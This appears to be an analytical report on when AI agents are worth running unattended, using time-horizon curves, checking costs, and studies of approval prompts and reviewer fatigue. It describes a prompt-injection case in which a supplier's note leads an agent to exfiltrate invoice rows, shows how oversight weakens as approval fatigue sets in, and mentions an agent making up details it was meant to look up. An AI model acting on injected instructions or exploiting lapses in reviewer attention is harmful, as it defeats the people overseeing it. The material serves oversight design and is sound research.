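The measured hazard rate could therefore fall with task length even if no agent becomes safer as it works. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that this could happen because some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are hard, with a constant hazard rate that gives a half-life of an hour and a half, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent then succeeds on 89% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 37% of eight-hour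 tasks. The hazard rate appears to fall, though it is constant within every task, because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes as length grows. A fixed difficulty at the start, such as understanding the instructions, would have a similar effect, as would consistently underestimating how long short tasks take people.

These explanations lead to different design advice. If the rate really falls during a task, early checks are worth more than late ones. If the tasks are mixed, sorting them into treacherous and easy kinds helps more than any rule about length. In this example, the agent succeeds on 79% of treacherous 30-minute tasks and 98% of easy ones.

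### How far the 80% horizon falls short

Published figures show that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter as long. Ord's constant-hazard model predicts 19 minutes, which he considered close enough given the noise. A Weibull model with shape 0.6 predicts 9 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits both the constant-hazard and Weibull models worse. METR first estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. For the 80% horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts 93 minutes and the Weibull model 44. Its 50% horizon was almost five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. Ord expected Hamilton's fit to give it a shape parameter close to a person's, which would have explained the discrepancy. He was puzzled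 when the estimate was similar to those for other agents, and he suspects noise, since there isn't much data on any single model.

METR reads its 80% and 50% horizons off the same fitted curve, so the ratio between them depends only on the curve's slope, and an error in the slope distorts the ratio. The fitting error that METR corrected in March slightly exaggerated the gap between the two horizons, but far too little to account for a ratio of one to eleven.

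The estimated 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". If it was exactly 16 hours, the longest task an office could hand over at 80% reliability would be about five hours under the constant-hazard model, two hours and 25 minutes under the Weibull model, and an hour and a half if the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon were the same as for Opus 4.5.

### How often people step in

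METR's agents work without human help, but people in a company may step in while an agent is working. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on tasks its researchers had given to coding agents between January and July. It used an AI classifier to judge the sessions, grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose over the period, but during the last six months people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

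So a success rate for those tasks that includes the runs in which people helped is more than twice the rate at which the agents succeeded alone. Nobody knows how many of the helped runs would have succeeded anyway. People may have intervened in some runs out of impatience, and they probably rescued others that were about to fail. Either way, they spent time paying attention, and the formula for the autonomy premium counts those minutes against the agent.

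OpenAI's November figures, described in the last section, count only tasks that agents finished on their own. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The kind of work matters about as much as its length. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure between August and October.

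Naam estimates that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is about 16 minutes. OpenAI's two October rates lead to the same number, though it looks implausibly short beside a 50% horizon of more than two hours. The rates are 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through these rates at the geometric midpoints of the two bands (2.8 and 5.7 hours), has a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A Weibull curve through the same points gives an 80% horizon of 10 minutes.

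The same calculation with the March rates of 23% and 13% gives a slope of 1, a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew to 2.6 times its length in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changed. The last section's estimate of fourfold to fivefold growth assumed a fixed slope, but the two pairs of rates suggest that the slope flattened. That supports Naam's claim that progress at 80% success has been much slower than METR's chart implies.

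The support is weak, though. Two points determine such a curve exactly, so no data remain to test it, and 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in either band. A change in what researchers delegate could also flatten the curve. Monitoring a training run, for example, could take a person most of a day, and agents succeed at it 79% of the time. If researchers delegated more tasks like that, success on long tasks would rise even if agents got no better at any given task.

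### When a check at the end pays for itself

An agent that fails often can still save time if someone checks its work. Let $L$ be the time the person would need to do the task, $p$ the agent's success rate and $r$ the time it takes to check the result. The person checks every result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is then $r + (1-p)L$, and this is less than $L$ when

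$$pL > r.$$

The success rate times the task length has to exceed the checking time. On the 8-hour task in the running example, the agent succeeds 25% of the time under a constant hazard rate and 35% under the Weibull, so the check can take up to 2 hours or 2.8 hours, respectively. On the 30-minute task, the limit is 25 to 28 minutes. The long task allows many more minutes of checking, but they are a much smaller share of the task's length.

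The same condition applies if the person sends a failed task back to the agent and checks each new result until one is right. That takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the expected time is $r/p$, which is also below $L$ when $pL > r$. In that case, retrying saves more time than doing the failed tasks by hand. This assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's results suggest they aren't. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and on those the person could keep checking wrong answers indefinitely.

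*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, gives realistic values for $r$ and $L$. They collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering design, and asked experienced professionals to blindly compare a model's work with a human expert's. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. Review therefore took 27% as long as doing the task, so a single attempt plus a review breaks even at a 27% success rate.

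GPT-4o succeeded on 12.5% of tasks and would have lost its user about an hour per task. GPT-5, at about 39%, would have saved 49 minutes, or about 45 after subtracting the few minutes it ran. That is a speed-up of 1.12 times, compared with 90 times when counting only the model's run time and ignoring reviews and failures. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these speed-ups with essentially the formula above, so the agreement is not evidence that the formula describes what happens in offices. Their contribution is the review time, which most discussions of AI productivity leave out. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models do better. If the times stayed the same, a 70% success rate would save almost three hours per task.

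If checking always takes 27% of the task length, the running example's 8-hour task takes 130 minutes to check. With a constant hazard rate, the agent's successes save 120 minutes, so the user loses 10. Under the Weibull they save 168 minutes, so the user gains 38. Whether the agent is worth using therefore depends on the choice of curve, which made little difference at 50%. The longest task for which the time saved covers the checking time is 7.6 hours under a constant hazard rate, 11.5 hours under the Weibull and 14.6 hours under the log-logistic curve.

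However, checking time is probably not a fixed share of task length. Automatic tests can check a program in minutes even if it took days to write, but to check a recommendation about which research direction to pursue, a reviewer may have to repeat most of the thinking. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success, has brought the largest gains where software can verify the answer. Agents are therefore likely to succeed most on the tasks that take the least time to check. An average over all tasks hides both the variation in checking time and its link to success.

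The formula also treats failed work as worthless, which understates its value when the person can repair it. It leaves out the time spent explaining the task to the agent, which belongs on the same side as $r$. Explaining a 30-minute job can easily take five minutes, or about 17% of the job's length, while a 20-minute explanation is only about 4% of an 8-hour job.

The success rate and the time saved may also be based on different people's working times, since METR times newcomers and the time saved depends on the person who would otherwise do the job. If the 30-minute job would take a newcomer between two and a half and nine hours, as in the last section, the Weibull gives the agent a success rate between 59% and 32% instead of 82%. The check is then worthwhile only if it takes less than 18 minutes at the 59% rate, or less than 10 minutes at the 32% rate.

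### When to skip the check

Whether the office can do without a check depends on what an unnoticed failure costs. Call that cost $D$, in minutes of skilled work, and include the time it eventually takes to do the job properly. Without a check, the expected loss is $(1-p)D$. With a check that catches every failure, it is $r + (1-p)L$. Skipping the check is cheaper when

$$(1-p)(D - L) < r.$$

Suppose the 30-minute task takes five minutes to check. At the Weibull's 82% success rate, the office should skip the check only if an unnoticed failure would take less than about 58 minutes to put right. At the constant-hazard rate of 92%, the limit is 90 minutes. A summary of a meeting for internal use might qualify. If the task is a batch of refunds and a mistake takes ten hours to put right, the agent needs a success rate of more than 99.1% to work unchecked. Under the constant-hazard model, the agent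 in the example reaches even 99% only on tasks shorter than 3.5 minutes, and under the Weibull only on tasks shorter than 12 seconds, so there is no useful task length at which it can handle refunds without review.

Reviewers miss some failures, which weakens the case for checking. Agents' mistakes can be hard to see. TechRadar's account of OpenAI's November report describes work that seemed finished but contained mistakes that took substantial human effort to correct. If the reviewer catches only half the failures, the check prevents only half the damage. On the 30-minute task, the time lost to an unnoticed failure then has to exceed 30 minutes by about twice as much as it would with a reviewer who catches every failure before a five-minute check is worth it. Better tests are the better response when failures do a lot of damage, because skipping a poor check saves little by comparison.

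An office can also measure the success rate on its own work instead of reading it off a curve. If an agent succeeds on 14 tasks of one kind in a row, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 80%. To be equally confident that the rate is above 99%, it needs 299 successes in a row, and someone has to check each one carefully. A refund desk could collect that many in a few weeks. A team with one 8-hour job a week would need almost six years, and by then it would have replaced the model many times.

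## Testing whether an unattended agent's lead grows with task length

An office that tries an agent on 299 of its own tasks learns how often the agent succeeds, but not whether a fixed pipeline would have done as well. To test whether the agent's lead over the pipeline grows with task length, a study has to run both on the same tasks, across many task lengths. No published study found so far does all of this, though several do part of it.

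### One model, two designs, many lengths

The tester chooses one model and collects tasks that people have timed, from a few minutes to a day or more. An unattended agent and a bounded design, both using that model, attempt every task several times. One automatic checker scores all the results, or reviewers score them without knowing which system produced each one.

The comparison has to match more than the model. *Inside the Scaffold* avoids benchmark scores because they mix the effect of a scaffold's architecture with those of the model, the prompts and incidental settings such as iteration limits and cost caps. The change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that such settings matter, since scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on text all at once.

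"Equal budgets" also needs a unit. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a set of 200 tasks about bugs in interactive software, the agent Grok 4.6 passed 59% of tasks, averaging 12 minutes and $6.41 per task, while Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5%, averaging 102 minutes and $0.76. Equal time and equal money would be very different rules for these two agents. Money is the better unit for comparing designs because a pipeline can spend what it has left on further attempts and keep one that passes its own checks.

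The bounded design is harder to test fairly than the agent, because a programmer has to write it for a particular kind of task. One pipeline can handle bugs of many sizes, since fixing any bug means finding the fault, repairing it and testing the repair. But no single pipeline could cover METR's suite, which includes tasks as different as fixing a faulty simulation and speeding up a slow trading program. The tester therefore needs several groups of similar tasks, each with short and long ones. Otherwise a difference between kinds of work could be mistaken for an effect of length. The comparison should also include the hours spent writing each pipeline, spread over all the tasks it will handle.

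A regression then summarises the results. Let $D$ be 1 for the unattended agent and 0 for the bounded design, $t$ the task length in hours and $p$ the chance of success:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bD + c\ln t + e\,(D \times \ln t).$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. The coefficient $c$ is negative because longer tasks fail more often. The coefficient $b$ is the agent's lead on a one-hour task, and $e$, the coefficient on the product term, measures how much that lead changes as tasks get longer. Claim (b), that the premium grows with task length, implies a positive $e$.

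This is METR's curve fitted to two systems at once. The slope $\beta$ from METR's formula equals $-c$ for the bounded design and $-(c+e)$ for the agent, so $e$ is positive only if the agent's success falls less steeply with length. A longer horizon alone does not make $e$ positive. In the running example, if both designs have a slope of 0.77, then $b$ is 1.07 and $e$ is zero. The agent leads by 20 percentage points on the 30-minute task, 26 points at two hours and 20 points on the 8-hour task. If the bounded design had a slope of 1, $e$ would be 0.23, and the agent would lead by 17 points on the 30-minute task and 26 points on the 8-hour task.

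### The lead rises and then falls

A constant hazard rate, the simplest assumption about how agents fail, predicts an even more pronounced rise and fall. With horizons of four hours and one hour, the agent's lead is

$$G(t) = 2^{-t/4} - 2^{-t}.$$

| Task length | Unattended agent | Bounded design | Lead (points) | Lead if both horizons double (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 94% | 4 | 2 |
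| 30 minutes | 92% | 71% | 21 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 71% | 25% | 46 | 34 |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 63% | 16% | 47 | 40 |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0.4% | 25 | 44 |
| 24 hours | 1.6% | about 0% | 1.6 | 12 |

The lead peaks at $t = 8/3$ hours, where its derivative is zero and $4 \times 2^{-t} = 2^{-t/4}$. Beyond that point, the lead shrinks because the bounded design's success rate is already low and falls more slowly than the agent's.

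Testers sampling the same curve could reach different conclusions about whether an unattended agent's lead grows with task length, depending on which lengths they compare. The two tasks in the running example have leads of 21 and 25 points, so a tester who tried only those might conclude that length hardly matters. Comparing five-minute and two-hour tasks would show the lead clearly growing, while comparing two-hour and 24-hour tasks would show it shrinking.

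When successes are valued by the labour they replace, the agent's lead peaks later, at a task length of about six and a half hours, but it still eventually falls. The lead is worth about 6 minutes of skilled work per attempt on the 30-minute task, 118 minutes on the 8-hour task, and only 22 minutes on a 24-hour task.

The product term can mislead here because $e$ can be positive even when the lead in percentage points barely changes. Under a constant hazard rate, this happens because the lead in log-odds grows from 1.5 on the 30-minute task to 4.4 on the 8-hour task. In a regression on the logarithm of the hazard rate, the product term would be zero, because the bounded design's hazard rate is four times the agent's at every length. The tester should choose the scale beforehand and report the lead in percentage points at each length alongside $e$.

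The unattended agent's lead on short tasks is small partly because of a ceiling effect. The bounded design already succeeds on 94% of five-minute tasks, so even a perfect agent could lead by only 6 points, and this one leads by 4. The agent removes about three quarters of the bounded design's failures on five-minute and 30-minute tasks, but only a quarter on 8-hour tasks, so by this measure its advantage is largest on short tasks. For a refund desk, where one mistake takes hours to fix, a 4-point lead on five-minute tasks may matter a lot.

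The hump also moves as models improve. If both horizons double, its peak stays the same height but moves to five hours and 20 minutes. The lead on the 30-minute task drops from 21 points to 12, and another doubling would cut it to 6. Claim (a) would then fit half-hour jobs better with every new model, provided the bounded design's horizon grows at the same rate as the agent's. If the bounded design's horizon stayed at one hour while the agent's reached 16, the lead at 30 minutes would instead grow to 27 points, close to the maximum possible gain of 29.

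### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose a length band has 50 tasks, each design tries each task once, and both succeed about half the time. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. A measured lead has to be about 20 points before the tester can rule out zero with the usual 95% confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 10 points, the tester needs about 390 tasks in that band.

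Claim (b) needs even more tasks, because it compares the leads in two bands, and both leads have sampling error. With 50 tasks in each band and success rates near 50%, the standard error of that comparison is 14 points. In the constant-hazard example, the lead grows from 21 points at 30 minutes to 47 at the peak, and a test of that size would detect the growth only about two times in three.

Running both designs on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard task then hurts both. If their results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 10 points to 7. A comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, apparently from METR's staff, defends METR's comparisons between models the same way. It says the confidence intervals are large, but mostly because of uncertainty about the tasks, which all the models share. Repeating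 runs reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of tasks. If the task lengths are wrong by a factor of two or three, as METR's single timings often are, some tasks end up in the wrong length band and any real trend looks weaker.

### Pipelines against agents on bug reports

The best-known direct comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), developers screened the tasks and estimated how long an engineer would need to work out and write each fix. Researchers have since abandoned the benchmark as flawed, so its results are now only of historical interest.

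Almost all the tasks are short. Epoch AI reports that annotators estimated 39% would take under 15 minutes, 52% would take 15 minutes to an hour, and only three tasks would take more than four hours. Fixes in the shortest group change five lines of code on average. METR found the estimates too optimistic, so the real times are probably somewhat longer.

On these short tasks, bounded designs were competitive with agents. *Agentless* (2024) introduced a find-and-repair pipeline that bars the model from choosing tools or planning. OpenAI tested GPT-4o, then its main model, with several open-source scaffolds, and Agentless did best, solving 33.2% of tasks. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) removed the scaffold altogether. They put the entire code environment into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts very long inputs, and solved 38% of tasks, compared with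 32% for carefully tuned agent scaffolds.

These results support claim (a) for the models of 2024 and early 2025, but they provide almost no evidence about (b), because the benchmark has so few long tasks. Ganhotra (2024) found that 14.2% of the benchmark's fixes touch more than one file, compared with about half in the larger SWE-bench training set. A pipeline that first locates the fault and then edits the code suits one-file fixes particularly well.

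Agentless did worse on other kinds of tasks. In *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a set of JavaScript tasks with visual elements, interactive agents solved 11.5% on average and Agentless solved 3.9%. A simpler bounded design, which retrieves relevant files and asks a model for a patch, solved 5.5%. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which collects longer tasks, reports results only from an agent scaffold because Agentless had trouble editing several files and scored low.

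Together these studies fit claim (b), since the pipeline kept up on short fixes and fell behind on longer ones. But the benchmarks differ in more than length. Agentless was designed around Python bug reports, and a different language or an extra file can break a pipeline even on a ten-minute job. Overfitting is another possible explanation, since years of tuning on SWE-bench may have helped some designs more than others. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) ran agents and Agentless on newer bug reports, and the same methods that did well on SWE-bench did much worse, with a best score of 19.25%.

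In 2024, OpenAI had nearly everything needed for the test: one model, several scaffolds including a pipeline, and time estimates for every task. But it published success by difficulty only as an average over all the scaffolds. The public leaderboard can't supply the missing breakdown by scaffold either, because entrants don't have to disclose how they got their results (*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, 2025).

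The most direct evidence from 2026 covers only short tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) had models write a single missing method in a software project, either in one call with the file supplied or as an agent that had to navigate the project itself. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 66.57 in the single call and 39.62 as an agent with ten steps. With 75 steps, the agent scored 63.51, about level with the single call. A smaller version with 7 billion parameters scored 5.85 in the single call and 24.51 as a ten-step agent. Both models had been trained for agent work, and both are far weaker than current leading models. Still, the agent's lead on the same short task ranged from −27 to +19 points depending on the model and step limit, so a test of claim (a) with one model and one step limit could give either answer.

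A single call has another disadvantage on longer work, because it has to read far more than an agent does unless the relevant parts of the project are selected for it. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) found that an agent's whole conversation on SWE-bench Verified averages under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agent reads only the parts of a project it needs. The disadvantage grows with the size of the project, though, and a large project can need only a small fix.

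### RE-Bench and the time allowed

RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering problems that METR uses, varies the time allowed on a task. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), which summarises the original results, reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with a two-hour budget, but that the experts scored twice as high as the AI with 32 hours.

This compares unattended agents with people, not with a bounded design, and it changes the time limit while keeping the tasks the same. People often cite it as evidence about long tasks, but at most it suggests that agents of 2024 gained less from extra time than people did, which is a reason to doubt that leaving those agents alone for longer would have been worthwhile.

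Newer models have probably changed the result. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, drawn from METR's run logs, gives pass rates of 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, measured against METR's eight-hour human average. The logs don't separate results by time budget, so they don't show whether people still do better than the models at 32 hours.

### Better scaffolds for the same agent

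More studies compare one agent scaffold with another. Both agents choose their own steps, so these studies can't measure the autonomy premium, but they can show whether a more elaborate scaffold helps more on long tasks.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* has the finest breakdown. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran 88 systems and reported success by the time estimates. Most used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Two models also ran in commercial coding products, including Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

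| Model and scaffold | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-SWE-agent | 93% | 88% | 74% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 91% | 84% | 71% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5, mini-SWE-agent | 92% | 81% | 50% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 86% | 74% | 50% | $0.65 |

Across the three bands of task length, the minimal scaffold leads by 2, 4 and 3 points for Opus 4.8 and by 6, 7 and 0 points for GPT-5.5, with no sign of growth. But the longest band has only 42 tasks, so its standard error is about 10 points. The minimal scaffold also cost two to three times as much per task, which may explain its lead. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are near the top. Claude Opus 5 solved 98%, 97% and 90% of the tasks in the three bands, which leaves little room for one design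 to beat another.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) made the comparison on much longer tasks. METR normally runs models in its own simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct repeats a loop of acting and reading the result, while Triframe has copies of the model advise on, propose and rate each action before the agent takes it. METR reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then repeatedly resampled the tasks at random and re-estimated the time horizons. Claude Code's horizon was longer than ReAct's in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex's was longer than Triframe's in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its estimated horizon.

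The result may not apply to offices, because people who use the two products mostly check on the work, while METR's agents ran unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a nonexistent user. METR also reports one time horizon per scaffold rather than success rates by task length, so a lead on long tasks and a deficit on short ones could cancel out.

Elaborate scaffolds can also hurt performance as the material grows. *LOCA-bench* (2026) varies how much text an agent must handle, not how long the task would take a person. At 128,000 tokens of description, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside Anthropic's agent framework than when run directly. The framework encouraged it to launch many parallel helpers in an environment it didn't know, which filled its context with irrelevant text. It later made up some of the details it was supposed to look up.

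### The closest study so far

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, come closest to the full test. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks per field in each of four length bands: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and longer. Ten open models tried each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, and the other added a notepad that the model saw again at every step.

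In the plain loop, average success fell from 76% in the shortest band to 60%, 51% and 52% in the others. Khanal and colleagues scored partial success as the weighted share of subtasks completed. By that measure, the notepad helped no model on the two longer bands. It made six models worse, by at most 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and left four about the same. In an earlier round with tasks of up to 30 minutes, two of the models had gained slightly from it. The notepad's advantage therefore shrank with length, probably because the notes piled up and used space and steps that the model needed for the work.

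The kind of work affected scores more than either scaffold did. Between the shortest and longest bands, the partial score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A test therefore needs the same kinds of task at every length. Even with 99 tasks in each band, the confidence interval on a single success rate near 50% was about 10 points either way.

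Both scaffolds let the model choose its own steps until it stops, so neither is a bounded design. Adding a bounded design would be cheap, since Khanal and colleagues estimate that all their runs cost $80 to $120, although leading commercial models would cost far more. Getting good task lengths would take more work. Khanal and colleagues estimated theirs and checked the estimates against their own working times on a sample. Having people do the 99 longest tasks even once would take at least 200 hours.

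## Counting the cost of approving every step

Compared with an unattended agent, the main disadvantages of a gated agent are the time a person spends on approval prompts (requests to allow one step before it happens) and the time the agent spends waiting for answers. By the simplest count, these take up the same share of a short task as of a long one.

### Prompts times seconds

Let $k$ be the number of prompts per hour of task length, $s$ the seconds a person needs to answer one, and $t$ the task length in hours. The person then spends

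$$m = \frac{k\,s\,t}{60}$$

minutes on approvals. The running example assumes 20 prompts per hour at 10 seconds each. The 8-hour task then has 160 prompts, which take 27 minutes, and the 30-minute task has 10, which take 100 seconds. Both amount to 5.6% of the task length. The cost is sixteen times as large on the long task but the same per hour of work, so on this count claim (b) holds for the total premium and fails for the premium per hour.

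The agent does nothing while a prompt is open. If the person answers at once, the agent is idle for only the same 100 seconds on the short task and 27 minutes on the long one. If the person takes five minutes to notice each prompt, the agent waits 52 minutes on the short task and almost 14 hours on the long one, 1.7 times the task length in both cases.

Many offices could tolerate some of that delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agent systems in detail. Only five had to respond in real time, and seven of the other 15 included human review with relaxed timing. Practitioners pointed out that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. A 14-hour wait would remove most of that advantage.

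Ten seconds is a plausible time for a quick decision but too short for a careful one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant, taking an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about office jobs of up to 12 steps. The median decision took 16 seconds when the prompt showed only a short description, and 33 to 39 seconds when it included the user's original instructions and the agent's earlier steps.

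The table combines these measured times with the invented rate of 20 prompts per hour:

| Time per prompt | 30-minute task | 8-hour task | Share of task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds (Yan) | 1.3 minutes | 21 minutes | 4% |
| 10 seconds (assumed) | 1.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 5.6% |
| 16 seconds (Hossain and colleagues, short description) | 2.7 minutes | 43 minutes | 9% |
| 33 seconds (Hossain and colleagues, evidence linked to the action) | 5.5 minutes | 89 minutes | 18% |
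| 39 seconds (Hossain and colleagues, evidence in time order) | 6.4 minutes | 103 minutes | 21% |

The prompt rate is even less certain than the time per prompt, because it depends on the product as well as the task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default settings of six coding agents. Three ask before editing a file in the project folder and three don't, so the same job could trigger dozens of prompts in one product and a handful in another.

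### What bends the line

Answering prompts takes 5.6% of the task's length, but an office cares about the share of its gain that this uses up. That share is larger on long tasks because the agent fails more often on them. In the running example, the agent replaces an average of 25 to 28 minutes of labour per attempt on the 30-minute task and 2 to 2.8 hours on the 8-hour task. Answering prompts uses up 6% to 7% of the gain on the 30-minute task and 16% to 22% on the 8-hour task. The difference would be smaller if a person noticed failing attempts early and stopped them.

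Answering an approval request carefully may also take longer later in a task. In one job Hossain and colleagues used, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so the person can spot the problem only by looking back at how the agent made the file.

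Suppose that checking the history takes half a second for each earlier step. The first prompt needs no extra time, and the last prompt of the 8-hour task needs 80 extra seconds. The total extra time grows with the square of the number of prompts, reaching about 23 seconds on the 30-minute task and 106 minutes on the 8-hour task. With this time included, careful approval would take 7% of the short task and 28% of the long one. The half-second is an invented figure, and a good display could reduce it, but any time spent checking each earlier step makes approval take a larger share of long tasks than of short ones.

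Prompts also interrupt other work. If it takes a minute to get back into that work, each prompt takes 70 seconds, and 20 prompts per hour of task length take up 39% of the task length. If the agent's run time is a tenth of the task length, the prompts come every 18 seconds, too often to do other work in between, so the person could instead sit and watch. Watching and answering takes just under 5 minutes on the short task and 75 minutes on the long one.

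Those are equal shares, but finding 5 free minutes is much easier than finding 75. If the person starts the 8-hour task at half past four and goes home an hour later, the agent still has a fifth of the work left and waits until morning. A half-hour task started at the same time is done before five. The delay therefore grows in jumps, which mostly affect long tasks.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports two cases in which people spent only 24 and 14 seconds intervening, while the agent's slow steps took up most of the time. Participants gave a neutral rating on whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. They were more satisfied with a version in which the agent stopped only when it needed them, so they didn't have to monitor it continuously.

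### Attention that fades

The count so far assumes that the 160th prompt gets as much attention as the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts probably concern routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

The same post describes an experiment that tests for it. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

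At 20 prompts per hour, a person reaches the 50th prompt two and a half hours into a task. The 30-minute task ends before then, while more than two thirds of the prompts on the 8-hour task come after it. If the refusal rate drops from 17% to 5% at that point, a dangerous command at a random place in the 8-hour task has about a 9% chance of being caught. Approval therefore takes as much work per hour on the long task but is about half as likely to catch a dangerous command.

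The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was using the result to justify a product change. Reviewers in other experiments were much more careful. With the plainest prompts, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study rejected 45% of unsafe requests, and people asked to approve every action in Yan's study blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's instructions. But half of the requests in the first study were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 in the second. Reviewers probably look harder when bad requests are common, and such requests are rare in ordinary work.

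Fatigue also depends on how many prompts a person has answered across all tasks. Sixteen half-hour tasks in a day produce the same 160 prompts as one 8-hour task. Breaks between tasks may restore some attention, but an office can't assume that its approvals are reliable just because its tasks are short. A later study by Anthropic found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week in the tool, which is plenty of time for habits to form.

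Simulations lead to a stronger conclusion, but they assume a particular form of fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, combined risk scores for 125 agent actions with a simulated reviewer who is perfect up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw about two thirds of the actions and the rest ran automatically. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The simulated reviewer also starts out far better than the paid testers, who missed more than four fifths of dangerous commands even when fresh, so fatigue could reduce the testers' protection by much less.

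Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the comparison between the two habits is more informative than the percentage.

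### One review at the end

An office can skip the prompts and have a person check the finished work instead. Suppose this review takes ten minutes, however long the task is. That is a third of the 30-minute task but 2% of the 8-hour task. If the review is the only restraint on the agent, dropping it saves ten minutes at either length, so the premium doesn't grow with task length. Per hour of work, the premium is sixteen times as large on the short task. Claim (b) fails in this case, and claim (a) is doubtful too, because a third of the task length is not a small loss.

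Real reviews probably take longer for longer tasks, but not in proportion, because the reviewer always has to open the work and recall what the task was. If a review took 5 minutes plus a tenth of the task length, it would take 8 minutes on the short task (27% of the task length) and 53 minutes on the long one (11%). The average review in GDPval took 27% of the time needed to do the work, but that average doesn't show how the share varies with task length.

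Answering the assumed prompts takes as long as a ten-minute review on a three-hour task, and less time on a shorter one. If approvals made the review unnecessary, an unattended agent with a review would take 8 more minutes of the person's time than the gated agent on the 30-minute task and 17 fewer on the 8-hour task. The premium would then grow with task length, as claimed.

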